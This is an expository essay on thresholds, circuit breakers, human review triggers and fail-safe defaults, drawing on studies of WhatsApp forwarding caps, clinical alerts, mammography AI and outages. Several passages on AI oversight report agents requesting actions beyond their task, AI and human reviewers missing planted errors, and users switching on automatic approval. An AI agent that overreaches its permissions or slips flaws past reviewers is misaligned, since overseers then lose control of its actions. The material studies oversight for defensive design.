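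The checks that US brokers have to run would probably not stop the sales in the simulation. An investor who sells 300 shares from an existing holding doesn't exceed a credit limit, and the order doesn't look like an error. To detect the problem, a broker would have to look at many customers' orders together or, like the order freeze, react to the price.

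## Limits on how fast content spreads

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the investigation headline reached every trading agent at the same time. Among people, a rumour usually spreads in steps as readers pass it on, and messaging and social media companies can limit those steps.

### When a message keeps growing

A branching process is the simplest model of such spread. Each person who receives a message passes it to R new people on average, so the nth round adds about Rⁿ readers. R is the loop gain of the spread. If it is below 1, the message dies out after reaching an average of

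$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

people, including the first. If R is above 1, the message may still die out by chance in the first few rounds. Otherwise it grows until most of the people it reaches have already seen it.

On a messaging app, R is the share of recipients who forward the message, times the number of chats they forward it to, times the number of new readers in each chat. A forwarding cap limits only the number of chats. Suppose 5% of recipients forward a message, each to as many chats as the app allows, and each chat adds eight new readers.

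| Cap | R | Rounds to reach a million people | People reached after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chats | 8 | 7 | 19 million |
| 5 chats | 2 | 19 | 511 |
| 1 chat | 0.4 | Never | Fewer than 2 |

The cap of five chats leaves R at 2, so the message still reaches a million people, but 12 rounds later, which is three days at six hours a round. That delay matters a great deal if the message is short-lived. If everyone loses interest after two days, or eight rounds, the message reaches only about 500 people under the cap.

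Even a cap of one chat doesn't guarantee that a message will stop spreading, because a chat can have many readers. If the message is so alarming that 15% of recipients forward it, R is 1.2 even with that cap, and the message reaches a million people in 66 rounds, or about two weeks. The table also overstates the effect of the caps because it assumes that everybody uses the full allowance. A cap of five has no effect on someone who forwards a message to two chats.

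### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp first limited forwarding after rumours led to killings in India, DW reports. On 19 July 2018 it announced a test that limited users to forwarding a message to 20 chats at once, according to Fortune (2018). India had a lower limit of five chats, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018), and an update on 21 January 2019 extended that limit to all users. In April 2020 WhatsApp limited the forwarding of "highly forwarded" messages, which NDTV defines as those already forwarded at least five times, to one chat at a time.

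This kind of limit suits WhatsApp because it doesn't depend on a message's content. The app encrypts messages end to end, so the company can't check them for falsehoods.

Meta reported in *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020) that total forwards fell by 25% worldwide after the earlier limits. In 2020 WhatsApp cut the limit for highly forwarded messages from five chats to one, and about two weeks later the company reported a 70% fall in these messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020). A fall of that size is plausible, since the new limit removes up to 80% of these forwards in the first round alone. But the company had no comparison group, and forwarding had just risen sharply because of the pandemic, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The figure also includes harmless messages, such as prayers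 and jokes, as well as hoaxes.

de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested the earlier caps independently. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections and tracked 784,000 different images. From the groups' shared members they built a network for each country, then simulated a message spreading through it. Users who received the message had some chance of sharing it, and a cap set how many groups they could share it with.

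In the model, limiting forwarding to five chats slowed the spread by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with WhatsApp's original limit of 256, but a highly contagious message still reached the whole connected network. That result is partly due to an assumption in the model's basic version that nobody ever loses interest, so a cap can do little except delay the message.

The researchers also limited how long messages lasted, with the cap at five. A message that lasted 100 steps reached more than half the users. In the real data, 80% of images disappeared within two days, which suggests that a delay would stop many of them. But when the simulation used the actual intervals between posts in India, where some posts looked automated, a contagious message reached 60% of users in 200 minutes. A delay helps much less against a message that spreads that fast.

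These simulations predate the one-chat cap and cover only public groups, whereas most WhatsApp conversations are private. Benevenuto's *Don't Break the Chain*, a later study of about 10 million messages from public groups, still describes a gap in what researchers know about how well the restrictions work.

The company counted messages, and de Freitas Melo and colleagues counted simulated users, so neither result shows whether the caps prevented any harm. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* links false rumours on WhatsApp to 29 killings in India and suggests that the limits may have contributed to the end of such attacks. It cites de Freitas Melo and colleagues for this, but they did not study violence.

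Reducing sharing doesn't necessarily change what people believe. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) describes a field experiment by Guess and colleagues that removed reshared posts from Facebook users' feeds. According to the title of the resulting 2023 paper, cited in *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), reshares amplify political news "but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions". This evidence concerns ordinary political news over a limited period, so it may not apply to a rumour about kidnappers, which can cause harm within hours.

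### Circuit breakers for viral posts

On a social network, much of a post's spread comes from the platform's recommendations. Suppose each share puts a post in front of 30 followers, and the recommendation algorithm shows it to 50 other people. If 2% of viewers share it, R is 1.6. Without the recommendations, R is 0.6 and the post fades even though nobody has removed it. If 4% of viewers share it, R is 1.2 even without the recommendations, so the post keeps spreading.

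Goodman and Kornbluh (2020), in *How social media platforms could flatten the curve of dangerous misinformation*, called for a circuit breaker modelled on the stock market's. Very fast growth in a post's views or shares would trigger it, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung version, *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation*. The platform would slow the post until a person had checked it, then either remove it or let it spread freely. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar proposal. Facebook was reportedly piloting something like it that year (Engadget, *Facebook is reportedly testing a ‘virality circuit breaker’ to stop misinformation*).

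Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, estimated what such a breaker might achieve. They collected tweets about 430 false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election and picked out bursts of rapid sharing. Their model fitted 454 of these bursts, with about 10.5 million posts. For each five-minute interval it predicts

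$$\text{expected posts} = e^{\alpha + \beta v}$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each burst and v is its "virality". Virality rises when accounts with many followers post about the story, and decays as people lose interest. To simulate a breaker, the researchers cut v by 10% from a chosen time onwards.

| Measure | Median fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything about the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
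| Remove everything after four hours | 55.6% |
| Breaker after four hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that cut each user's sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after three misleading stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| Aggressive combination | 63.0% |

The breaker's 10% cut to v has a large effect because v is in an exponent. If βv is 5, the cut lowers the expected number of posts in the next interval by 39%, before any effect on later rounds. As Pisani and colleagues point out, the model has no network or recommendation algorithm. A real breaker would pause recommendations, so the 10% is an assumption about how much that pause would reduce v.

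The estimate of 45.3% also assumes the platform catches every misleading story within four hours. In the modest combination, the breaker acts after two hours but on only 5% of stories, and the platform later removes a fifth of those. The breaker probably accounts for no more than a few percentage points of the 53.3%, with most of the rest coming from the prompts and the bans. The aggressive version doubles the breaker's strength and coverage, halves the response times and assumes prompts cut sharing by 20%.

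Twitter never tried these measures in an experiment that could test the model. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also had to cap posts in their own simulation at twice the observed number in any interval, because a small fraction of runs would otherwise have grown out of control. They say it is unclear how far smaller bursts would reduce harm. Because the data contain only misleading stories, the model does not estimate how much true news the same breaker would delay.

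Fact-checking is also slow. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) found that Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate corrections, was slow compared with the spread of posts, and that X displayed only 10.1% of the notes. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), about 13% of posts with at least one note have a displayed one. A breaker that waited for this system would often get no verdict, and the platform would have to decide whether to continue the pause or let it lapse.

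A chronological feed requires no judgement about individual posts, because it permanently switches off personalised recommendation for all of them. Pisani and colleagues simulated one with a model fitted to Italian political and news accounts on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. The chronological feed lowered engagement modestly, spread users' attention over more accounts and made audiences less segregated in every month. Prompts that encouraged people to think about accuracy also lowered engagement, but left segregation almost unchanged. The model doesn't distinguish true posts from false ones, so the results don't show whether either measure would make the debate more accurate.

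### Sharing friction

A platform can also slow the spread by making each share take more effort. In October 2020 Twitter began asking users to add a comment before they retweeted. It reported that retweets and quote tweets together fell by 20%, according to Input.

*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested prompts that asked participants to reconsider when they chose to share disinformation. After an existing type of prompt, 77.9% still chose to share, compared with 66.3% after one designed to distract them from their emotions. If real users responded the same way, the prompts would multiply R by these fractions, which would stop messages with an R of up to about 1.3 and 1.5 respectively, but not one with an R of 2. Participants only stated what they would do, so the effect on a real platform may well be smaller, especially once people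 have seen the prompt many times.

### True news, workarounds and private thresholds

*Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) acknowledges that friction slows harmful and benign content alike. Friction and speed limits can delay a flood warning as easily as a hoax about a flood. They can also unintentionally affect some sources more than others. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, studied over 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and found that Twitter's 2020 change reduced sharing significantly more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones.

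Facebook's demotion of a New York Post story about Joe Biden's family shows what a false trip can look like. After the FBI warned about a possible Russian disinformation operation, Facebook demoted the story while it waited for fact-checkers. In a letter to Congress, Zuckerberg (2024) wrote that the story was not Russian disinformation, that Facebook shouldn't have demoted it, and that the company no longer demotes posts in the US while waiting for a check. A viral breaker would respond to a story's speed rather than to suspicion about its source, but a true story would lose reach in the same way.

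Kornbluh replies, in an interview with Roberts (2020), that a breaker still lets everyone post and only withholds amplification. That is a good answer for a political story that can wait a few hours, but not for urgent information such as an evacuation order. A better defence of WhatsApp's cap is that it begins only after several forwards, so it mainly affects messages that travel far. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2026), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, estimate that harmful viral content there reaches almost five times as many users as normal content. The cap therefore probably slows harmful messages more than normal ones, without anyone having to judge their content.

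In a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared several measures, including an extra confirmation click. Reminding people that misinformation exists worked best, reducing the sharing of false news and increasing the sharing of true news. This is a strong reason to prefer a reminder to a plain delay if the goal is to protect accurate news.

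People can also get round the limits. WhatsApp's cap applies to each act of forwarding, so a determined user can repeat it, as MacRumors (2020) noted. De Freitas Melo and colleagues pointed out that in 2019 users could still send a message to 256 contacts at once through a broadcast list. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention screenshots and links to other sites as ways past measures aimed at specific posts. A cap is still useful, because R is an average and most people won't repeat a forward twenty times. But it works better against casual sharing than against an organised campaign, which may have paid staff or software to do the forwarding.

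The hardest objection to answer is that a platform that sets its own circuit breaker's threshold has a reason to set it too high, because it earns money from posts that spread widely. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a theoretical model in which a platform that maximises engagement favours filter bubbles that amplify misinformation. Outsiders generally can't see which posts a platform has slowed.

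In June 2025, the British regulator Ofcom proposed in *Pushing platforms to go further* that platforms should not recommend material with signs of illegality until somebody has reviewed it. This circuit breaker would respond to what the material contains instead of how fast it spreads. Ofcom's decision of 16 November 2026, in its *Statement* (2026), describes the recommendation measure only for children's feeds, and it still has to go through Parliament.

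Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) covers emergencies such as riots. It recommends that platforms at higher risk prepare a plan, which might include having people review posts that are going viral. Each platform chooses its own indicators of a crisis. The scheme excludes misinformation that is neither illegal nor harmful to children as the law defines it. Platforms must record an analysis after a crisis, and Ofcom can ask to see it, but they don't have to publish it.

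Under a separate set of proposals, the largest services, including WhatsApp, would have to publish assessments of how their safety measures affect free expression, according to Ofcom's summary. They would also have to notify a recognised news publisher and allow it to respond before acting against its content, with limited exceptions. Giving notice first would protect true reporting in cases like the New York Post's, but it would also slow a breaker's response to a false story from a recognised publisher.

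## Triggers that hand a case to a person

Goodman and Kornbluh's proposed circuit breaker for viral posts is a review trigger, since it ends with a person checking the post. A review trigger has five parts: a score, a threshold, a queue of waiting cases, a reviewer, and a default action that the system takes on a case until the reviewer answers. The score may be the size of an output, the model's uncertainty, or the input's distance from the training data.

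The default action, which the program takes until a person replies, is easy to overlook. Suppose bordeebook's program starts at $134.97 and has to ask its owner about any price above $500. In the sixth round it computes $562. If the default is to keep the old price, the book stays at $443 until the owner replies, so the climb stops even if the owner never looks. If the default is to go ahead unless the owner objects, the price reaches $1,147 after three days without a reply.

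Sometimes a system can't safely wait for a person or go ahead without one. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* discusses pumps that continuously adjust a drug's dose to a patient's blood pressure. If such a pump malfunctions, it could switch to a fixed infusion rate within set limits while an alarm alerts the staff.

### How many cases to automate

In selective prediction, a model answers the cases it is confident about and passes on the rest. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) cites work on the idea from as early as 1957. Let p̂ be the model's confidence in its answer and τ the lowest confidence at which the system acts without a person. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the two standard measures of such a policy:

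$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases with } \hat{p} \ge \tau}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers with } \hat{p} \ge \tau}{\text{cases with } \hat{p} \ge \tau}$$

Suppose a model decides 10,000 insurance claims. It is 99% confident in 5,000 of its decisions, 95% confident in 3,000, 80% confident in 1,500 and 60% confident in 500, and these confidence levels match how often it is right.

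| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors among automated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 7.0% |
| 70% | 95% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 80% | 2.5% |
| 97% | 50% | 1.0% |

The table leaves out the reviewers' mistakes. At a threshold of 90%, people decide 2,000 claims, and the model would have got a quarter of those wrong. If the reviewers get 5% wrong, the error rate over all 10,000 claims is 3%. If they approve whatever the model suggests, the error rate is 7%, the same as with no review.

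*READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether a company's AI agent is ready for use, treats human review as part of the system under test. In one of its results, reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy without review. But to reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. The second system's scores probably identified its mistakes better, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

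Developers can also train a model to choose "I don't know" as an answer, as Kang and colleagues did with photographs. *GLiDE* distinguishes this from a threshold, which users can change without retraining the model. An application can use both methods.

### When dangerous cases are rare

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and a trigger catches 95% of the dangerous cases but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and the trigger flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless cases. The share of flagged cases that are dangerous is

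$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

A more sensitive trigger would hardly change the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. Even if it caught all 100 dangerous cases, the share would still be about 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 16%. At five minutes a case, reviewing all 5,090 flagged cases takes 424 hours, or about four and a half hours for each dangerous case found. That much time may be reasonable for finding a cancer but not for finding a mispriced paperback.

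Reviewers are also worse at spotting what they seldom see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect and notes that reviewers who see the same low rate of positive cases can develop the same bias. Their misses are then correlated, so a second or third opinion helps less than one would expect.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes estimating how many errors slip through by planting known flaws and measuring the share that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. This is worth doing, although *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is.

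### A prescribing alert that worked too well

Patients are much more likely to bleed if they take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial, published in 2010, of a strong alert against prescribing the two together. The trial began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals and involved nearly 2,000 clinicians. For half of them, pharmacists continued their usual practice of phoning to warn about the risk.

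For the others, the ordering software blocked the second drug. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it only by phoning the pharmacy or entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, which was deliberately inconvenient. Only seven alerts ended with a clinician entering that reason.

The alert greatly changed prescribing. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 equivalent cases in the control group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but a difference remained at the end of the study.

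The hospitals' ethics board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert. After about six months it stopped the trial because the alert had delayed or prevented necessary treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get a preventive course of it. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

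Four patients is a lot when the alert affected only 52. But the trial did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The main measure could not show this, because it counted a success whenever a clinician did not reorder the drug, even if the patient needed it. The rule considered only the two drugs and one exception, but the right decision depended on the rest of the patient's condition.

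### Warnings that people override

Dismissible alerts avoid those delays, but people dismiss most of them. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps compare each programmed dose with a library of limits. A nurse can override a soft limit but not a hard one.

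| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Overridden | Share of recorded corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 68.0% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large change of rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

The last column makes hard limits look better than the data support. Souza and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, count every hard-limit alert as a correction, but a nurse can also respond by running the pump without the library. Not every override is a mistake, since many alerts appear when staff are adjusting a dose as planned. Wider limits would reduce these alerts, but *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* notes that they also allow overdoses within the permitted range.

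A hospital in Shanghai uses three strengths of alert for prescriptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple reminders stopped 0.99% of the prescriptions they flagged in 2024. Warnings, which require the doctor to revise the prescription or give a reason, stopped 54.2%, and mandatory blocks stopped 96.91%. This suggests that requiring a reason helps, but the three levels covered different problems, which may explain some of the difference. Once doctors had given a reason, the system stopped only 3% of prescriptions, and the study did not check whether the reasons were good.

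If a pharmacist is online, the doctor's reason goes to the pharmacist. If the pharmacist doesn't reply within 30 seconds, the prescription goes through. This default keeps patients from waiting, but it means a busy pharmacist approves prescriptions by doing nothing. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 of the 123,914 flagged prescriptions, and about a fifth of those reviews timed out.

Cutting the number of alerts seems to make people less likely to override them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts. It also describes a medical centre whose staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the centre redesigned the system to produce 75% fewer alerts, staff accepted the remaining ones more readily.

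More specific alerts may have a similar effect. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% for the others. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again. A rule that checked past prescriptions could have skipped many of those alerts.

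The evidence on patients' health is weaker. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that most studies did not meet its quality criteria. Only two of the 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

People who dismiss a warning trust their own judgement over the machine's, but when a model offers an answer, they often defer to it, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' correct ratings fell from 80% to 20%, and very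 experienced ones' from 82% to 46%.

AI errors can still mislead people who have been trained to look for them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases lowered the average score by 14 percentage points.

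A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showed half of 72 physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw neither, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points). The light would not warn of an error that all three models shared.

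Deference may be weaker in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's reports were practically indistinguishable from other doctors' notes. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the reports wholesale, but the analysis compared notes in general and did not test what doctors do with a wrong recommendation.

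*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who reviewed an AI agent's requests one by one approved 40.3% of those that went beyond what the task needed. In the first 94 valid submissions, permission policies that people wrote beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual review.

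Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so the user could not make an informed decision.

*Counting the Bandages* describes an experiment with AI reviewers that separates effort from ability. When the reviewers were told correctly that 30% of drafts contained an error, they looked up at least one figure in all 40 reviews. When they were told 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases. Whenever they looked up a line that exposed the error, they corrected it. People may fail in a similar way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which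 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that could not reveal them.

### A second reader

Some of the best evidence that a review trigger can work comes from breast-cancer screening. In a Swedish trial, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

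*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with the same rate of false positives. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women emerged with AI and 1.76 without. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline could be due to chance, but the trial shows that the AI method was not appreciably worse on this measure. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The default was safe because one radiologist, instead of two, still read each mammogram with a low score.

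In a German breast cancer screening system, an alert appears after a radiologist finds nothing suspicious in a scan that the AI rates as highly suspicious. The alert marks the region and prompts the radiologist to look again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,233 such alerts among 260,739 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. About 9% of the alerts ended in a cancer diagnosis, compared with a diagnosis rate of about 0.6% among all screened women.

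The radiologist commits to a reading before seeing any alert, so the alert can't influence that reading. Reviewing the alerts takes little time because there are so few. The overall benefit is less certain than in the Swedish trial because radiologists chose when to use the system and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes it.

Even a good threshold may need resetting at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold.

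### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Ideally, a trigger would detect such shifts by itself and send unfamiliar inputs to a person. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that detectors of unfamiliar inputs still score highly on a standard image test. They do much worse on harder tests.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain that a classifier's confidence measures how clearly it can choose between the classes it knows, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A network trained to tell cars from trucks learns only what separates the two, so if a dog has some truck-like features, the network may confidently label it a truck. An ambiguous image of a familiar object can therefore look more suspicious than an image of a new kind of object.

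One study tested 14 image models with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, common uncertainty scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, more than 99% of such a detector's flags are false alarms. Larger models did better, but even the largest made errors that no detector using its internal signals could remove. Training a model on examples of "anything else" helped only when they resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later.

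In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials. They withheld whole groups of materials, such as nitrides or cubic crystals, from training and measured how often a detector rated a random withheld material as stranger than a random familiar one. The best detector averaged 53.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even classifiers trained on examples of both familiar and withheld materials averaged only 54.3%, though they were nearly perfect in a few cases. The network's internal signals often apparently contained no usable information for telling the two apart.

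A missed shift doesn't always matter, though. In 111 of the 264 test settings, the networks predicted the withheld materials at least as accurately as the familiar ones. Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether setting aside the materials ranked as most suspicious removed the worst predictions. The detectors achieved 14% to 37% of the improvement that a perfect ranking of the errors would have given, which is some help but far too little for a safety check.

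Detectors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs miss some of them because the model focuses on something else. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to classify skin lesions from images without ink marks, then added images with ink marks. One common detector did 31.5% better on red ink, which resembles a lesion, than on black ink. Most of the 40 detectors they tested had a similar weakness.

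*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested whether detectors could accept familiar objects in an unfamiliar style while flagging new kinds of object. Earlier detectors missed 79% to 98% of the new objects, and the best versions of the paper's own method still missed 56% to 58%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors and found that success on one kind of shift does not carry over to others.

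A plain range check is more dependable when there are only a few measured inputs. The shop could send any advertising budget above $10,000 to its owner, because no budget in its records is higher. A range check would miss new combinations of ordinary values, such as a camel outside a desert. More elaborate distance measures can rank inputs backwards, as they did on Rocha and colleagues' rings.

### When review is too slow

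*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the delay in reviewing an AI agent's work into three parts: from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. If the total delay is D, each round of a feedback loop takes time T and the loop gain is g, then a deviation grows during the delay by a factor of

$$g^{D/T}$$

The booksellers' loop took a day per round, so a three-day delay doubled the price. With the same gain and ten-second rounds, a five-minute delay would multiply the deviation by about 1,250. At that speed, a threshold low enough to leave time for review would trip on almost any ordinary fluctuation. The only practical solution is to pause the loop by default and then ask a person. Knight Capital's system made about 1,500 trades a second, so even a one-minute review would have allowed about 90,000 more trades.

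In slower loops, a reviewer can also step in too late if the score responds to damage already done. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where people could take over conversations from an AI agent. Takeovers worked better when an algorithm had detected a technical problem or a person had started them. They helped much less when the algorithm reacted to a customer's mood, because by then the customer was already upset.

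The review queue adds delay when a novel situation makes many cases look suspicious at once. Suppose a team can review 6,000 cases a day and normally receives 5,090. If the number received triples for one day, 9,270 cases are left over. The team can clear 910 of these a day on top of its normal load, so the backlog lasts more than ten days, and a dangerous case may be anywhere in it. Reviewing the highest-scoring cases first helps if the model's scores are still reliable, which is doubtful in a novel situation.

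Some developers instead have a person intervene after only a few steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This limits how far an error can grow between reviews, but it also loses much of the time automation was supposed to save.

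## When a limit spreads the failure

When a limit trips, a server, a generator or a trader stops working, and the rest of the system has to manage without it. This can push other parts towards their own limits, so limits meant to protect each part can make the whole system fail. Stop-loss orders did this in the simulated stock market, where each automatic sale lowered the price towards the next agent's stop.

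### Ten servers and a shared load

Suppose ten servers share a load of 80, so each carries 8, and each shuts down if its load rises above 10. If one fails, the other nine carry 8.9 each. If a second fails, the remaining eight carry exactly 10 each. If a third fails, the remaining seven carry 11.4 each, and all seven shut down.

More generally, if n units each run at a share u of their limit, the system survives the loss of k units as long as

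$$k \le n(1-u)$$

Here that gives 10 × 0.2 = 2. If demand grows by 19%, to 9.5 per server, losing any one server stops them all. Tests that switch off one or two servers at the old load would not reveal this.

Electricity grids follow the N-1 rule, which requires them to keep working after losing any single component. A second problem is dangerous if it occurs before operators have restored that safety margin. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes such a case. A broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt line, generation in one part of the grid then fell unexpectedly, and within minutes other lines were increasingly overloaded.

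Load shedding, which means dropping part of the load on purpose, can stop this kind of cascade. If the operator of the ten servers turns away 10 of the 80 units of work before the last seven servers trip, those seven carry 10 units each and stay on. Seven eighths of the work then gets done instead of none.

### Cloudflare's limit of 200

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One filter is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to have come from a bot. Every few minutes, the network's machines receive a new file that lists the model's inputs, called features. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software reserved memory for at most 200 (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

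That morning, a change to database permissions caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows, and the file grew past 200 features. (Prince also says it doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so one of the figures must be imprecise.) The program detected that the file was too long but had no instructions for handling the error, so it crashed. Visitors to many customers' websites saw error pages for about three hours.

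A limit of more than three times normal use was reasonable. The crash did the damage, and keeping the previous file would have avoided it. The fault was hard to recognise because only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. It kept recovering and failing again, which led staff to suspect an attack. They eventually stopped production of new files and distributed an old one.

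Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Any rules they had for blocking bots would also have blocked many real visitors.

### Failing open, closed or stale

A check fails open if it lets everything through when it breaks, and fails closed if it blocks everything. As with setting a threshold, choosing between them depends on how common harmful cases are and how much harm a miss or a false trip would do.

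Suppose 30% of a website's requests come from bots, and turning away a customer does ten times as much harm as admitting a bot. Counting the harm from one admitted bot as 1, failing open does an average of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 units of harm per request, and failing closed does 0.7 × 10 = 7. For a login system, suppose only 1% of attempts come from intruders, but admitting one does a thousand times as much harm as locking out an employee. Counting the harm from one locked-out employee as 1, failing open does an average of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units of harm per attempt, and failing closed does 0.99 × 1, or about 1. Cloudflare's login service for company applications failed closed during the outage, so everyone whose login failed saw an error page instead of reaching the application.

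The share of harmful cases may rise once the check is down, because attackers who know that a filter fails open have a reason to break it.

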